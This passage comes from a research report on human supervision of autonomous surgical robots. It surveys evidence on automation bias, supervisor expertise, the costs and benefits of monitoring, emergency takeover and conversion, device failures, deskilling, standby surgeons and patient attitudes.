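| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on a working system would see little reason to prefer the veterans. When the advice was wrong, the veterans were the most accurate, but it still misled them more than half the time, and participants with moderate experience were only five percentage points more accurate than those with almost none.

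The radiologists' expertise was in the medical task, but Jiang, Sikka and colleagues studied expertise with the robot itself in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). In their study, 27 people supervised a tracked robot as it explored tunnels in a simulator. Eleven were novices with little or no experience of robotics or AI, 11 were intermediate, and five were experienced.

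Each participant watched four recorded runs, each with a failure the researchers had designed. In three, the robot got stuck. In the fourth, it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Participants could step in once per run by placing a marker on the map to show the robot where to go. The researchers then simulated what would have happened next and measured how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

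Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced supervisors, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. Experienced supervisors gave it longer to recover by itself and placed their markers so that it moved away from the obstacle. Intermediate and experienced supervisors improved on what the robot achieved alone, but novices made no significant difference, and some made the result worse.

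Novices were also about as confident in their interventions as the experienced group, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. Intermediate participants averaged only 4.2. Eight people did not answer, so these averages come from very few people, but they suggest that a hospital should not judge supervisors by how confident they feel.

Expertise helped most when the failure was obvious. In the run where the robot chose the wrong tunnel, it never stopped or hit anything, and only a few participants noticed the mistake. The robot covered more ground alone in that run than it did with human help. A surgical robot that clips the wrong tube without pausing would be making a similar mistake.

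Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced supervisors, and their results from tunnels may not apply to surgery. A supervisor can safely wait while a robot tries to free itself from a tunnel wall, but a surgical cutter could sever a nerve before it corrects itself. The novices' habit of stepping in early might therefore be better in surgery. The experiment still shows that familiarity with a robot is by itself useful to a supervisor, and a person can gain that familiarity without being a surgeon.

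In surgery, a supervisor often needs to notice an injury. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* tested how well surgeons do this, using videos of real operations in which surgeons had accidentally damaged the pancreas or the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. In one video, surgeons certified in keyhole surgery recognized the injury 84.6% of the time without software highlighting the anatomy. Another group of certified surgeons recognized it 70.4% of the time with the highlighting, but the difference was not statistically significant. Uncertified surgeons did better with the highlighting than without it.

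Surgeons' ability to spot injuries is valuable for this work, but about one certified surgeon in seven missed a real injury in a video, even without AI advice that could have misled them. They had been told to record injuries, so they had more warning than a supervisor gets during a routine operation.

*AISIM* compared general practitioners, trainee radiologists and qualified radiologists. Their odds of agreeing with an AI tool's diagnosis were 3.8 times as high when they could see it, even though all three of the tool's top suggestions were wrong. The study found no significant difference between the groups, but its estimates are so imprecise that a specialist might be several times less prone to following the tool's errors than a general practitioner, or twice as prone.

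None of these experiments compares surgeons with nurses, technicians or people from outside medicine at watching a surgical robot. A useful trial would show all of them the same long recordings, with a realistic number of errors, and measure how many each group caught in time to prevent harm. It would have to count different kinds of error separately. A trained technician could probably learn to spot a lost tracking marker or a cutter that has left its path. Recognizing that a cutter on the right path has met a tendon, or that a clip is closing on the wrong duct, takes knowledge of anatomy. How much of that knowledge a person could acquire without becoming a surgeon is unknown and may differ between knee and abdominal surgery.

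### When monitoring is worth its cost

A supervisor can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake, but can also stop one that is working correctly. A needless stop lengthens the anesthetic and may leave a task half done, so monitoring has costs as well as benefits. Monitoring pays when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·C

Here *p* is the share of the robot's actions that are wrong, and *d* is the share of those that the supervisor catches in time. *H* is the harm that an uncaught error does. On the other side, *f* is the share of correct actions that the supervisor wrongly stops, and *C* is the cost of each needless stop. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)·d·H gives

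p/(1 − p) > (f/d)·(C/H)

so the outcome depends on two ratios: needless stops to catches, and the cost of a stop to the harm of an error.

The figures for the first ratio come from the gallbladder experiment, in which the surgeons rejected 39.4% of wrong suggestions and 23.1% of correct ones, so *d* is 0.394 and *f* is 0.231. If a needless stop is a tenth as bad as an error, monitoring is worthwhile when the robot is wrong in more than about 5.5% of its actions. If a stop is a hundredth as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.6%.

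Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions and gets 2% of them wrong. The supervisor catches about 8 of the 20 errors and interrupts about 226 of the 980 correct actions. If each of those interruptions does a tenth as much harm as an error, together they do as much harm as about 23 errors, and the patient would be better off without the supervisor. If each does a hundredth as much harm, together they equal about two errors, and the supervisor is well worth having.

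These figures are illustrative. They come from still frames and mock overlays, and no hospital would accept a supervisor who stopped nearly a quarter of a robot's correct actions. Real supervisors would probably intervene much less, which would lower both *d* and *f*. The table compares the surgeons' rates with those of a hypothetical supervisor who catches 20% of errors and stops 1% of correct actions.

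| Cost of a needless stop | Break-even error rate with the surgeons' rates | Break-even error rate with the restrained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the harm of an error | 37% | 4.8% |
| A tenth of the harm | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| A hundredth of the harm | 0.6% | 0.05% |

The restrained supervisor misses twice as many errors as a supervisor must catch to look competent on a simple test, but is still worth having with much better robots. Training that only teaches people to be suspicious could therefore do harm by raising *f* as well as *d*.

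The consequences of stopping also differ between robots. Pausing an eye laser for a moment matters little, whereas abandoning a robotic bone cut halfway is much more serious. Errors range from a slightly crooked stitch to a torn artery, so it may make sense to watch for a few catastrophic errors and leave the trivial ones to the robot.

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but research on rare events suggests that it falls as *p* falls. Making a robot ten times more reliable would then cut the number of errors a supervisor catches to less than a tenth. At some level of reliability, a person who watches for small errors will do more harm than good. Robots may never reach that level for errors that could kill the patient, because *H* is so large compared with the harm from a pause.

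### Alarms, forced pauses and planted errors

Warning people that a machine makes mistakes is the easiest remedy, but it does not work very well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which people classified pictures of cells with help from a simulated AI. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned. People without the AI erred only 4% of the time. The warning helped more afterwards, when participants had to work without the AI. The unwarned group then repeated the AI's mistake in 24% of those cases, compared with 15% in the warned group.

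More thorough education may not solve the problem either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how AI models work and how to spot their errors. The physicians then diagnosed six cases, and half of the physicians received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. They still leaned toward the wrong advice. A newsletter's account is weak evidence, but it agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training.

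A more promising idea is for the robot to raise an alarm when it is uncertain. Most participants in the tunnel experiment wanted the robot to ask for help, and novices wanted it most. Some surgical robots already do something similar, as STAR does when the bowel moves too far. But these alarms respond only to what the robot can measure, so they don't help with an error its software does not register, such as the wrong turn in the tunnel.

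If errors are rare, many alarms will be false even when the detector is good. Suppose a detector catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct actions. If one action in 100 is wrong, only about one alarm in six will be real. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies the anatomy around the gallbladder, warns that surgeons may ignore repeated alerts of little value, and that an alert is useless if it comes after a dangerous movement has begun. It recommends that displays show uncertainty simply and avoid "green-light language" that seems to authorize a cut.

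Showing the machine's reasoning is not a safe substitute for an alarm. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers altered 30% of an AI's recommendations on mammograms without telling the six radiologists who used them. Heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, made the wrong recommendations more persuasive. Six radiologists are too few to settle the question, but a robot's supervisor may well take a similar display as evidence that the robot is right.

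To make the supervisor think before it goes on, a robot could stop before every irreversible cut and wait for the supervisor to identify what it is about to cut. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the general idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by making people decide before they saw the AI's advice. People then relied less on wrong advice, but they liked these designs least. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, which would also show how often the AI's result leads clinicians to abandon a correct judgment.

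If a supervisor only has to click to let a paused robot continue, clicking is likely to become a habit. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeated acceptance can turn a surgeon's reasoning into "passive confirmation." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Stopping a robot should therefore be at least as easy as letting it continue, as it already is with the foot pedals on the water jet and the eye laser.

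Because real errors are rare, hospitals could plant false ones to give supervisors more to catch. Airport security software does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see weapons more often than passengers bring them. A hospital could not let a robot make a real mistake in a patient, but it could show the supervisor a false tracking error on the screen or replay a faulty operation in a simulator between cases. The 1993 aircraft experiment gives this idea some support, since people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But none of the experiments above tested whether planted errors keep surgical supervisors alert, and a supervisor who has seen many tests may mistake a real emergency for another one.

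## Taking over from the robot and rescuing the patient

The best argument for having surgeons supervise is that a supervisor must deal with errors as well as catch them. If an autonomous robot fails halfway through an operation, someone who can operate has to finish it. On this view, a supervisor without surgical training could do little more than press the stop button and call for help.

Robots sometimes fail partway through an operation. In the 2003 hip trial, surgeons finished 18% of the Robodoc operations by hand, and the team took over in one of the four robotic appendix removals in rabbits. But the argument for supervision by surgeons also depends on the patient being unable to wait for a surgeon to come from elsewhere. A patient with a torn artery in the chest cannot wait, but one with a half-milled knee usually can. The argument also depends on surgeons still being able to do the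 operation themselves after years of watching robots.

### The steps of a takeover

Someone has to notice the problem, stop the robot, make the patient safe, work out what the robot has done to the anatomy, and then continue the operation.

Stopping a robot by withdrawing all its instruments at once can be dangerous, because removing one that is clamped on a bleeding vessel restarts the bleeding. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) surveyed a panel of 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and their assistants, about how to detach a robot in an emergency. All 40 who answered the last round agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until someone has controlled the bleeding another way. The survey was about robots that a surgeon steers. An autonomous robot would need a command that holds one arm still while the others withdraw,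 and its supervisor would have to know which arm to hold.

Sometimes a surgeon can continue the operation by steering the robot's arms from a console. If the robot has broken, or the patient needs open surgery or chest compressions, the team has to undock the robot. Someone straightens the instruments, releases them from the tissue and pulls them out, then frees the arms from the ports in the patient's body and moves the cart away. *Standardising robotic system setup* warns that the cart will not drive away while any arm is attached to its port. Staff may need a hexagonal key to open the jaws of a stuck instrument, and a manual lever to move the cart if the power fails. Nurses and assistants already do much of this work, so a new profession could learn it.

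*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) timed six operating-room teams as each responded three times to a simulated cardiac arrest in a mannequin attached to a robot. On average, they began undocking the robot 13 seconds after the heart stopped and took another 31 seconds to finish. They started chest compressions after 58 seconds in the first round and 32 in the third. The slowest attempt took 106 seconds. In an earlier study of routine operations, the same staff had needed four to six minutes to undock, so people can undock much faster when they have to.

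Those times measure the mechanical part of a takeover under good conditions. The monitor showed the cardiac arrest plainly, and nobody had to stop any bleeding or continue an operation. A surgeon who has been steering the robot also knows what has happened inside the patient, whereas one taking over from an autonomous robot has to work out which tubes it has clipped, what it has cut, and whether it has damaged anything outside the camera's view.

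Research on self-driving cars offers a rough analogy. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to and there was no emergency. After the automation hands over, drivers also need time to steady their steering, about 35 to 40 seconds in *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014). A surgeon can often pause where a driver can't, but altered anatomy is harder to take in than a road. Someone who has watched the whole operation should need less time than someone who has just walked in, which is a point in favor of having the surgeon do the monitoring.

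### How often surgeons convert, and why

Conversion rates show how often a robotic operation needs someone who can operate another way. The large series are all of operations with robots that surgeons steer.

*Conversion to Thoracotomy During Thoracoscopic vs Robotic Lobectomy* (Servais, Miller and colleagues, 2022) examined 27,695 operations in which American surgeons removed a lobe of the lung through small incisions. Surgeons converted 6.0% of the robotic operations to open surgery, compared with 11.0% of those done with ordinary keyhole instruments. But the robotic conversions were more often emergencies, and more often due to an injured blood vessel. After conversion, 3.1% of the robotic patients and 2.2% of the keyhole patients died, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

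Conversion rates vary a lot between operations. *Real-world performance of the SSI Mantra™ robotic system* reports that surgeons converted 152 (4.1%) of 3,694 robotic operations of many kinds. They converted 17.7% of one type of rectal removal and of repairs to hernias in old surgical scars, but few operations on the breast, head or neck. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* gives robotic conversion rates of 8.1% and 1.7% from two randomized trials of rectal cancer surgery. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* reports that surgeons abandoned the robot in 3 of 295 operations.

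Most conversions may not be emergencies. *How Does a Robotic Lung Resection Programme Evolve?* describes 46 conversions, 87% of them elective. Surgeons most often switched because the operation was going slowly or would be easier another way (14 cases), and less often because of bleeding or an injured vessel (6 cases). Only eight of the 46 patients had open surgery, and the others had ordinary keyhole operations. In *Emergency Conversion Preparedness Is Paramount in Robotic Thoracic Surgery* (2025), however, Shehata, Watkins and Servais write that most conversions in the American data were emergencies. The two papers count different conversions, because the American figures include only those to open surgery.

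Elective conversions pose a different problem from bleeding for a supervisor from outside surgery. Before anything has gone wrong, the supervisor has to judge that the operation is not progressing or is heading for trouble, and that judgment comes from having done the operation many times. Shehata and colleagues advise surgeons to convert before they are forced to, because delay leads to more blood loss and more complications.

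The worst emergencies are uncommon. *Emergency rollout and conversion procedures during the three-arm robotic open-thoracotomy-view approach* cites a multicenter study in which 35 of 1,810 robotic lung operations (1.9%) involved a catastrophic event such as severe bleeding. When a vessel tears, surgeons usually have to open the chest. In *Reporting of patient safety incidents in minimally invasive thoracic surgery*, French surgeons reported 91 vessel injuries during keyhole and robotic chest surgery, and 79% led to conversion to open surgery.

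Surgeons disagree about how dangerous an emergency conversion is. Voltolini, Tombelli and Mugnaini (2022), in *Conversion from VATS and RATS lobectomy to open thoracotomy*, point out that in the American data more patients died after emergency conversions than after elective ones. Shehata and colleagues write that an emergency conversion does not raise mortality if the team does it promptly and effectively. Both claims could be true, because the second excludes conversions that went badly.

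An autonomous robot might need more conversions than these figures suggest, because its own mistakes would add to the problems caused by the patient's anatomy. But it might need fewer at first, because hospitals would probably start with easy cases.

### Who does what when an artery tears

Shehata and colleagues describe how their team converts to open surgery during robotic lung surgery. The surgeon presses on the bleeding vessel with one of the robot's instruments and announces the conversion. The camera stays in so everyone can still see. The team makes a small opening in the chest at a place they marked beforehand, and the bedside assistant pushes a sponge on a stick against the vessel. The surgeon stays at the console until the sponge is in place, then scrubs and comes to the table. The team undocks the robot, and the surgeon widens the opening and repairs the vessel. If there is no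 qualified assistant, the surgeon leaves a robot arm pressing on the vessel and makes the opening personally.

In this sequence, one person can temporarily control the bleeding and another can then repair the damage. All 42 members of Ryan and colleagues' panel who voted on the question agreed that a bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it before the surgeon has scrubbed in, if the patient needs it and the assistant has the training. Some bedside assistants are trainee surgeons, but in Britain others are surgical care practitioners, who usually come from nursing or similar jobs and train to assist at operations.

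The panel's vote is limited evidence against the claim that only a surgeon can begin a rescue. It records what experts think should happen, and nobody has yet tested the panel's recommendations in practice. The panel also assumed that a surgeon was sitting at a console in the same room and would be at the table within a minute or two. An assistant who opens an abdomen with no surgeon nearby is in a much worse position.

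In Hübler and colleagues' simulations of cardiac arrest, by contrast, the anesthesiologist led the response, and the surgeon mainly got the robot out of the way. A supervisor from another profession could do that just as well after enough practice.

### Robot failures reported to the FDA

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarizes an analysis of 10,624 MAUDE reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, electricity arced in 10.5%, and an instrument moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6%. System and software errors accounted for 5.0%.

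Teams switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of the reported events, or roughly one operation in 2,250. That is far below the conversion rates in the surgical series, so surgeons apparently convert much more often because of the patient than because the robot fails. However, hospitals do not report every failure. The robot malfunctioned in 10 of 295 operations (3.4%) in the hysterectomy series, where the researchers counted malfunctions themselves, while the FDA reports amount to only 0.6% of operations. The hysterectomy surgeons used a different robot, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many minor failures go unreported.

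These figures are old, and newer ones are less complete. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner et al., 2024) found 546 problems with hip-replacement robots in reports from 2017 to 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during surgery. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these counts without the number of operations. A report also does not establish that the robot was at fault. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* describes a case in which a patient died after the surgeon misread the anatomy and cut an artery.

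Autonomy would blur this distinction further. A robot could misread the anatomy and cut an artery even though every motor and sensor worked as designed. Such an error could do more harm than a broken instrument, but a hospital that looked only for malfunctions would miss it.

### Whether surgeons who watch can still operate

The case for requiring a surgeon rests on manual skill and judgment about anatomy, which surgeons acquire by operating. If robots do most of the operating, surgeons will get less practice, and the hospital may end up paying for a surgeon who can no longer rescue the patient. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation does the same to plant operators, leaving them the hardest part of the job and taking away the practice that prepared them for it.

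The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

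The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that this was a loss of skill. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening program, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could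 lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

The study's figures raise another doubt. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the software on, which is no better than before they had it. They may have become less attentive whether or not the software was on, and the software may have made up for only part of the loss. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would produce the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

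*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. It counted patients with a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
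| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors were affected because they were still using the software on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop. That would make it a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. If the same is true of surgeons, they may recover when a hospital stops using its robots, but they could still be affected while it uses them every day and expects surgeons to take over without warning.

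*Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The danger may be greater in surgery than in colonoscopy, because the doctors in both studies still steered the camera and removed the growths themselves, while a surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot stops practicing with their hands.

Airline pilots are closer to that situation, though flying is only an analogy. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots were still mostly able to read the instruments and control the plane by hand. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognizing when an instrument had failed. If surgeons are similar, they might still be able to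 sew after years of watching a robot, but struggle to make sense of a half-finished operation.

Trainees are a bigger worry, because they have no skill to fall back on. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) compared how American trainees learned open and robotic surgery. In open surgery, they did more of the operation as they improved. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon could do nearly everything alone from the console, and trainees did much less. Only a minority became competent, often by practicing with less supervision than the rules required. An autonomous robot could leave neither the trainee nor the senior surgeon any part of the operation to perform.

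Software may help some trainees learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI software did better in later examinations than those who learned without it. However, the study included only six doctors, and the software pointed out growths while the trainees performed the colonoscopies.

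### Manual cases and emergency drills

The obvious remedy is to have supervising surgeons do some operations by hand, but nobody knows how many would be enough. *Robotic Care Outcomes Project (ROBOCOP) for elective cholecystectomy* found that surgeons who removed more than 35 gallbladders a year had about half the odds of converting to open surgery. This gives a sense of scale, although it doesn't measure how well surgeons handle emergencies, and busy surgeons may get easier patients. If a surgeon who now removes 100 gallbladders a year handed 70 of them to a robot, the remaining 30 would be fewer than 35.

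A hospital could avoid this by giving all its manual operations to a few surgeons, but then the other surgeons would be poor at rescuing patients. There is also a problem of fairness, because if the robot becomes better than the surgeons, some patients must have the worse operation to keep the surgeons in practice. Hospitals would more likely operate by hand on patients whom the robot can't handle. Those difficult cases would be good practice for experienced surgeons, but beginners need to start with easy ones.

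Simulation poses no risk to patients and can include events that a surgeon might otherwise meet once in several years. It clearly helps teams learn to coordinate their actions in an emergency. Hübler and colleagues ran their third round three to five months after the second, without telling the teams in advance, and the teams were faster than in either earlier round. The teams had kept working with the robots in the meantime, which may explain some of the improvement. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where repeated drills cut emergency undocking from three minutes to 40 seconds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites another program, in which 20 simulated conversions during prostate surgery cut the time to convert by 55.2%.

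These drills teach a team to detach a robot and open a patient quickly. They do not show that someone who rarely operates can sew up a torn artery. Drills therefore answer the concern that emergencies are rare, a problem for every surgeon, well, but they answer the concern about lost manual skill less well. They also support the case for a new profession as much as the case for surgeons, since most of what they teach is not surgery.

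### A surgeon on standby

The third reply is to split the job. A supervisor from another profession watches the robot, and a surgeon who operates every day stays close enough to take over. The surgeon stays in practice, and the supervisor can become expert in the robot.

Doctors already do some procedures in which someone else would have to rescue the patient. Most of the Polish colonoscopists were physicians, not surgeons, and a physician who tears the bowel generally needs a surgeon to repair it. Cardiologists who open narrowed heart arteries with a balloon cannot do the bypass operation that a patient may need if the artery tears. Aversano, Lemmon and Liu (2012), in *Outcomes of PCI at Hospitals with or without On-Site Cardiac Surgery*, randomly assigned 18,867 patients to have the balloon treatment at hospitals with or without heart surgeons. After six weeks, 0.9% of patients had died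 at the hospitals without heart surgeons and 1.0% at the hospitals with them.

This trial is the best evidence that a rescuer can be some distance away, but its result depends on the cardiologists in the room, who could treat most complications themselves through the catheter. The trial also excluded some high-risk patients. It supports having a skilled doctor in the room and a surgeon elsewhere, instead of a surgeon in the room. Replacing that doctor with a technician would be a much bigger step.

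Whether standby works for a given operation depends on time. The surgeon will be soon enough if

*n + a + u + c < T*

where *n* is the time the supervisor takes to notice the problem and call, *a* is the time the surgeon takes to arrive, *u* is the time needed to understand what has happened, *c* is the time needed to control the problem, and *T* is how long the patient can wait.

Suppose an artery loses half a liter of blood a minute. An adult has about five liters and is in grave danger after losing two, so *T* is four minutes. If the supervisor calls the surgeon after 15 seconds, and the surgeon needs two minutes to arrive, one to understand the situation and two to control the bleeding, the surgeon is more than a minute late. But if the supervisor also presses on the artery after one minute and reduces the bleeding by nine-tenths, the patient loses half a liter in that first minute and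 takes another 30 minutes to lose two liters in total. These numbers are illustrative and ignore transfusion, but they show why slowing the bleeding matters much more than how quickly the surgeon arrives.

A standby surgeon can replace a surgeon in the room if the supervisor can keep the problem under control until the surgeon arrives. In an open wound, this may only require pressing hard in the right place. Inside a closed chest or abdomen, the supervisor would have to perform surgery, either by steering an instrument onto a vessel that blood may be hiding or by cutting the patient open.

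The supervisor also needs the authority to act. In the drills that Büdeyri and colleagues describe, only the console surgeon or the anesthesiologist may order an emergency undocking. *The robotic PIANO* argues that an automated function remains unsafe, however capable it is, if nobody is sure who may override it or recover from its failure. A surgeon who operates every day may well be operating on someone else when called, so a hospital would have to keep a surgeon free.

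### How soon someone has to act

The times in the table are rough estimates based on the kind of injury, not measurements.

| Procedure | What goes wrong | How soon someone must act | Where the surgeon has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of a lung | A lung artery tears | Seconds to press on it, minutes to open the chest | In the room |
| Removing a gallbladder | An artery near the liver bleeds heavily | Seconds to minutes | In the room, unless the supervisor can hold the bleeding |
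| Removing a gallbladder | The robot cuts the main bile duct | Hours to days | A specialist, possibly at another hospital |
| Joining two ends of bowel | The join leaks | Usually days later | On call |
| Cutting the prostate with a water jet | The prostate keeps bleeding | Minutes | In the room or close by |
| Replacing a knee | The artery behind the knee tears | Minutes to control the bleeding, a few hours to restore blood flow to the leg | In the hospital, if the supervisor can control the bleeding |
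| Replacing a knee | The robot stops halfway through a cut | Tens of minutes | In the hospital |
| Reshaping the cornea | The laser stops partway | No emergency; resume or reschedule | Able to give advice |
| Any operation under general anesthesia | The heart stops | Seconds to begin, and within two minutes at most | Not needed for the first response |

A hospital has to staff for the fastest emergency an operation can cause, even if slower ones are more common. If a gallbladder robot injures an artery, someone in the room must be able to keep the bleeding under control, however rarely this happens.

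## Arguments for and against requiring a human supervisor

No robot has yet shown that it can control serious bleeding, so for now any operation that might cause it needs a person nearby who can. Researchers disagree about what should happen once robots get better. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) made an early case for supervised autonomy, arguing that people are good at judgment and improvising, while robots are precise and don't tire. The paper described full autonomy as unlikely in the near future but a potential goal, because it could make surgery more consistent and bring it to remote areas.

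Their case for keeping a human supervisor depended on abilities robots lacked in 2017, above all judgment. That case weakens if robots acquire judgment. Other arguments for a supervisor, such as those based on patients' wishes, could still apply however much robots improve.

### Anatomy and events that the robot has not met

Khanna and colleagues note that even routine operations can involve unexpected events, findings that change what the operation has to achieve, natural variations in anatomy, and the effects of earlier surgery. They consider these less predictable than road traffic. They also appeal to Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words. Surgeons develop judgment by practicing on many different patients, and Khanna and colleagues think AI may never match it.

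The paradox is mainly a problem for engineers who have to write rules. SRT-H, the robot that placed clips and made cuts on pig gallbladders, learned from demonstrations, so nobody had to explain in words how to hold a gallbladder. A robot could eventually train on more unusual cases than a surgeon sees in a career, but none has yet. According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, developers still train surgical AI on too few cases, typically dozens, for it to work reliably elsewhere. The evidence that robots haven't yet acquired a surgeon's tacit knowledge is therefore much stronger than the case that they never can.

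Surgery requires some judgment even when nothing unexpected happens. Yip and Das point out that expert surgeons disagree about which knee-to-hip angles are acceptable in a knee replacement, so a robot has no correct answer to learn. A person can settle this when approving the plan, without having to watch the cutting.

A better reply is that a supervisor may not be able to prevent the errors that unusual anatomy causes. At a military health meeting in August 2026, Heather Agler, an official in the FDA's office for surgical devices, presented slides titled *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026). She warned that a robot may fail to adapt to unique anatomy, that it may carry out an error before the user can interrupt, and that people lose track of what is happening when they interact less with a device. If a robot mistakes the main bile duct for the tube it is supposed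 to cut, the supervisor has perhaps a second or two to stop it.

The risk of unusual anatomy is a better argument for having a person check the anatomy before each irreversible step than for having one watch continuously. The person checking would still be a human supervisor, but would work only at a few fixed moments when the robot pauses.

### What patients and the public want

Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) surveyed 11,004 American adults in December 2022 for *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*. After reading about robots that could one day complete operations on their own, 40% said they would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery and 59% said they would not. People who had already heard of such robots were evenly split, while those who had not heard of them were opposed by 74% to 24%. The researchers did not ask whether having a surgeon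 in the room would change anyone's answer.

Jain and Fosch-Villaronga questioned 750 people online for *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*. Sixty-three percent were comfortable with fully autonomous surgery, and 88% were comfortable with it under medical supervision. The 63% includes people who were only slightly comfortable. Without them, it is 37%.

The gap of 25 percentage points may understate the value that people put on a supervisor. The first question covered operations that surgeons only supervised as well as operations in which they took no part, so some of the 63% may have pictured a surgeon standing by. About four in five respondents were 35 or younger, and most patients who need surgery are older.

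Two other studies come close to comparing supervised with unsupervised robots. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2020 survey of 1,221 Americans, who liked autonomous surgery less than semi-autonomous surgery. However, the survey defined a semi-autonomous robot as one that guides the surgeon and never acts without the surgeon's input, which is not supervised autonomy. Shen and colleagues also concluded that safety and reliability drive people's attitudes. This is plausible, but respondents gave inconsistent answers to the questions meant to measure each of these two factors.

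For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at a hospital in Tennessee. Fifty-six percent were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but all 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present. Only 14% were as willing if the robot would control decisions that could leave them disabled. Some also asked whether a surgeon who relied on robots would still be able to take over. Fewer than one in ten of the patients the researchers contacted took part, so the 56% is a rough figure.

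Better evidence may come from Romania. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to show about 300 adults four descriptions of AI helping to plan facial reconstruction. In the most autonomous version, the surgeon reviews the AI's plan but rarely changes it. By asking the same people about every level, the researchers hope to find the point at which acceptance drops. They had no results when they published the plan in September 2026, and their study covers AI that helps plan surgery, not robots that perform it.

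Most people want a human present, and patients have a strong claim to decide who is in the room while they are unconscious. That is a reason to offer them a supervisor, but not necessarily to require one. A patient might prefer an unsupervised robot because it has a better record than the local surgeons, or because the alternative is a year's wait, and a strict requirement would take away that choice. Several of Wu and colleagues' patients saw the appeal of robots for places with few surgeons, including one who had traveled four hours to the hospital.

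Patients can give informed consent to surgery by an unsupervised robot only if they know the risks, and nobody can yet tell them how often such a robot would injure them. Until someone can, requiring a supervisor protects patients from having to decide without that information.

### Whether people and AI do better together

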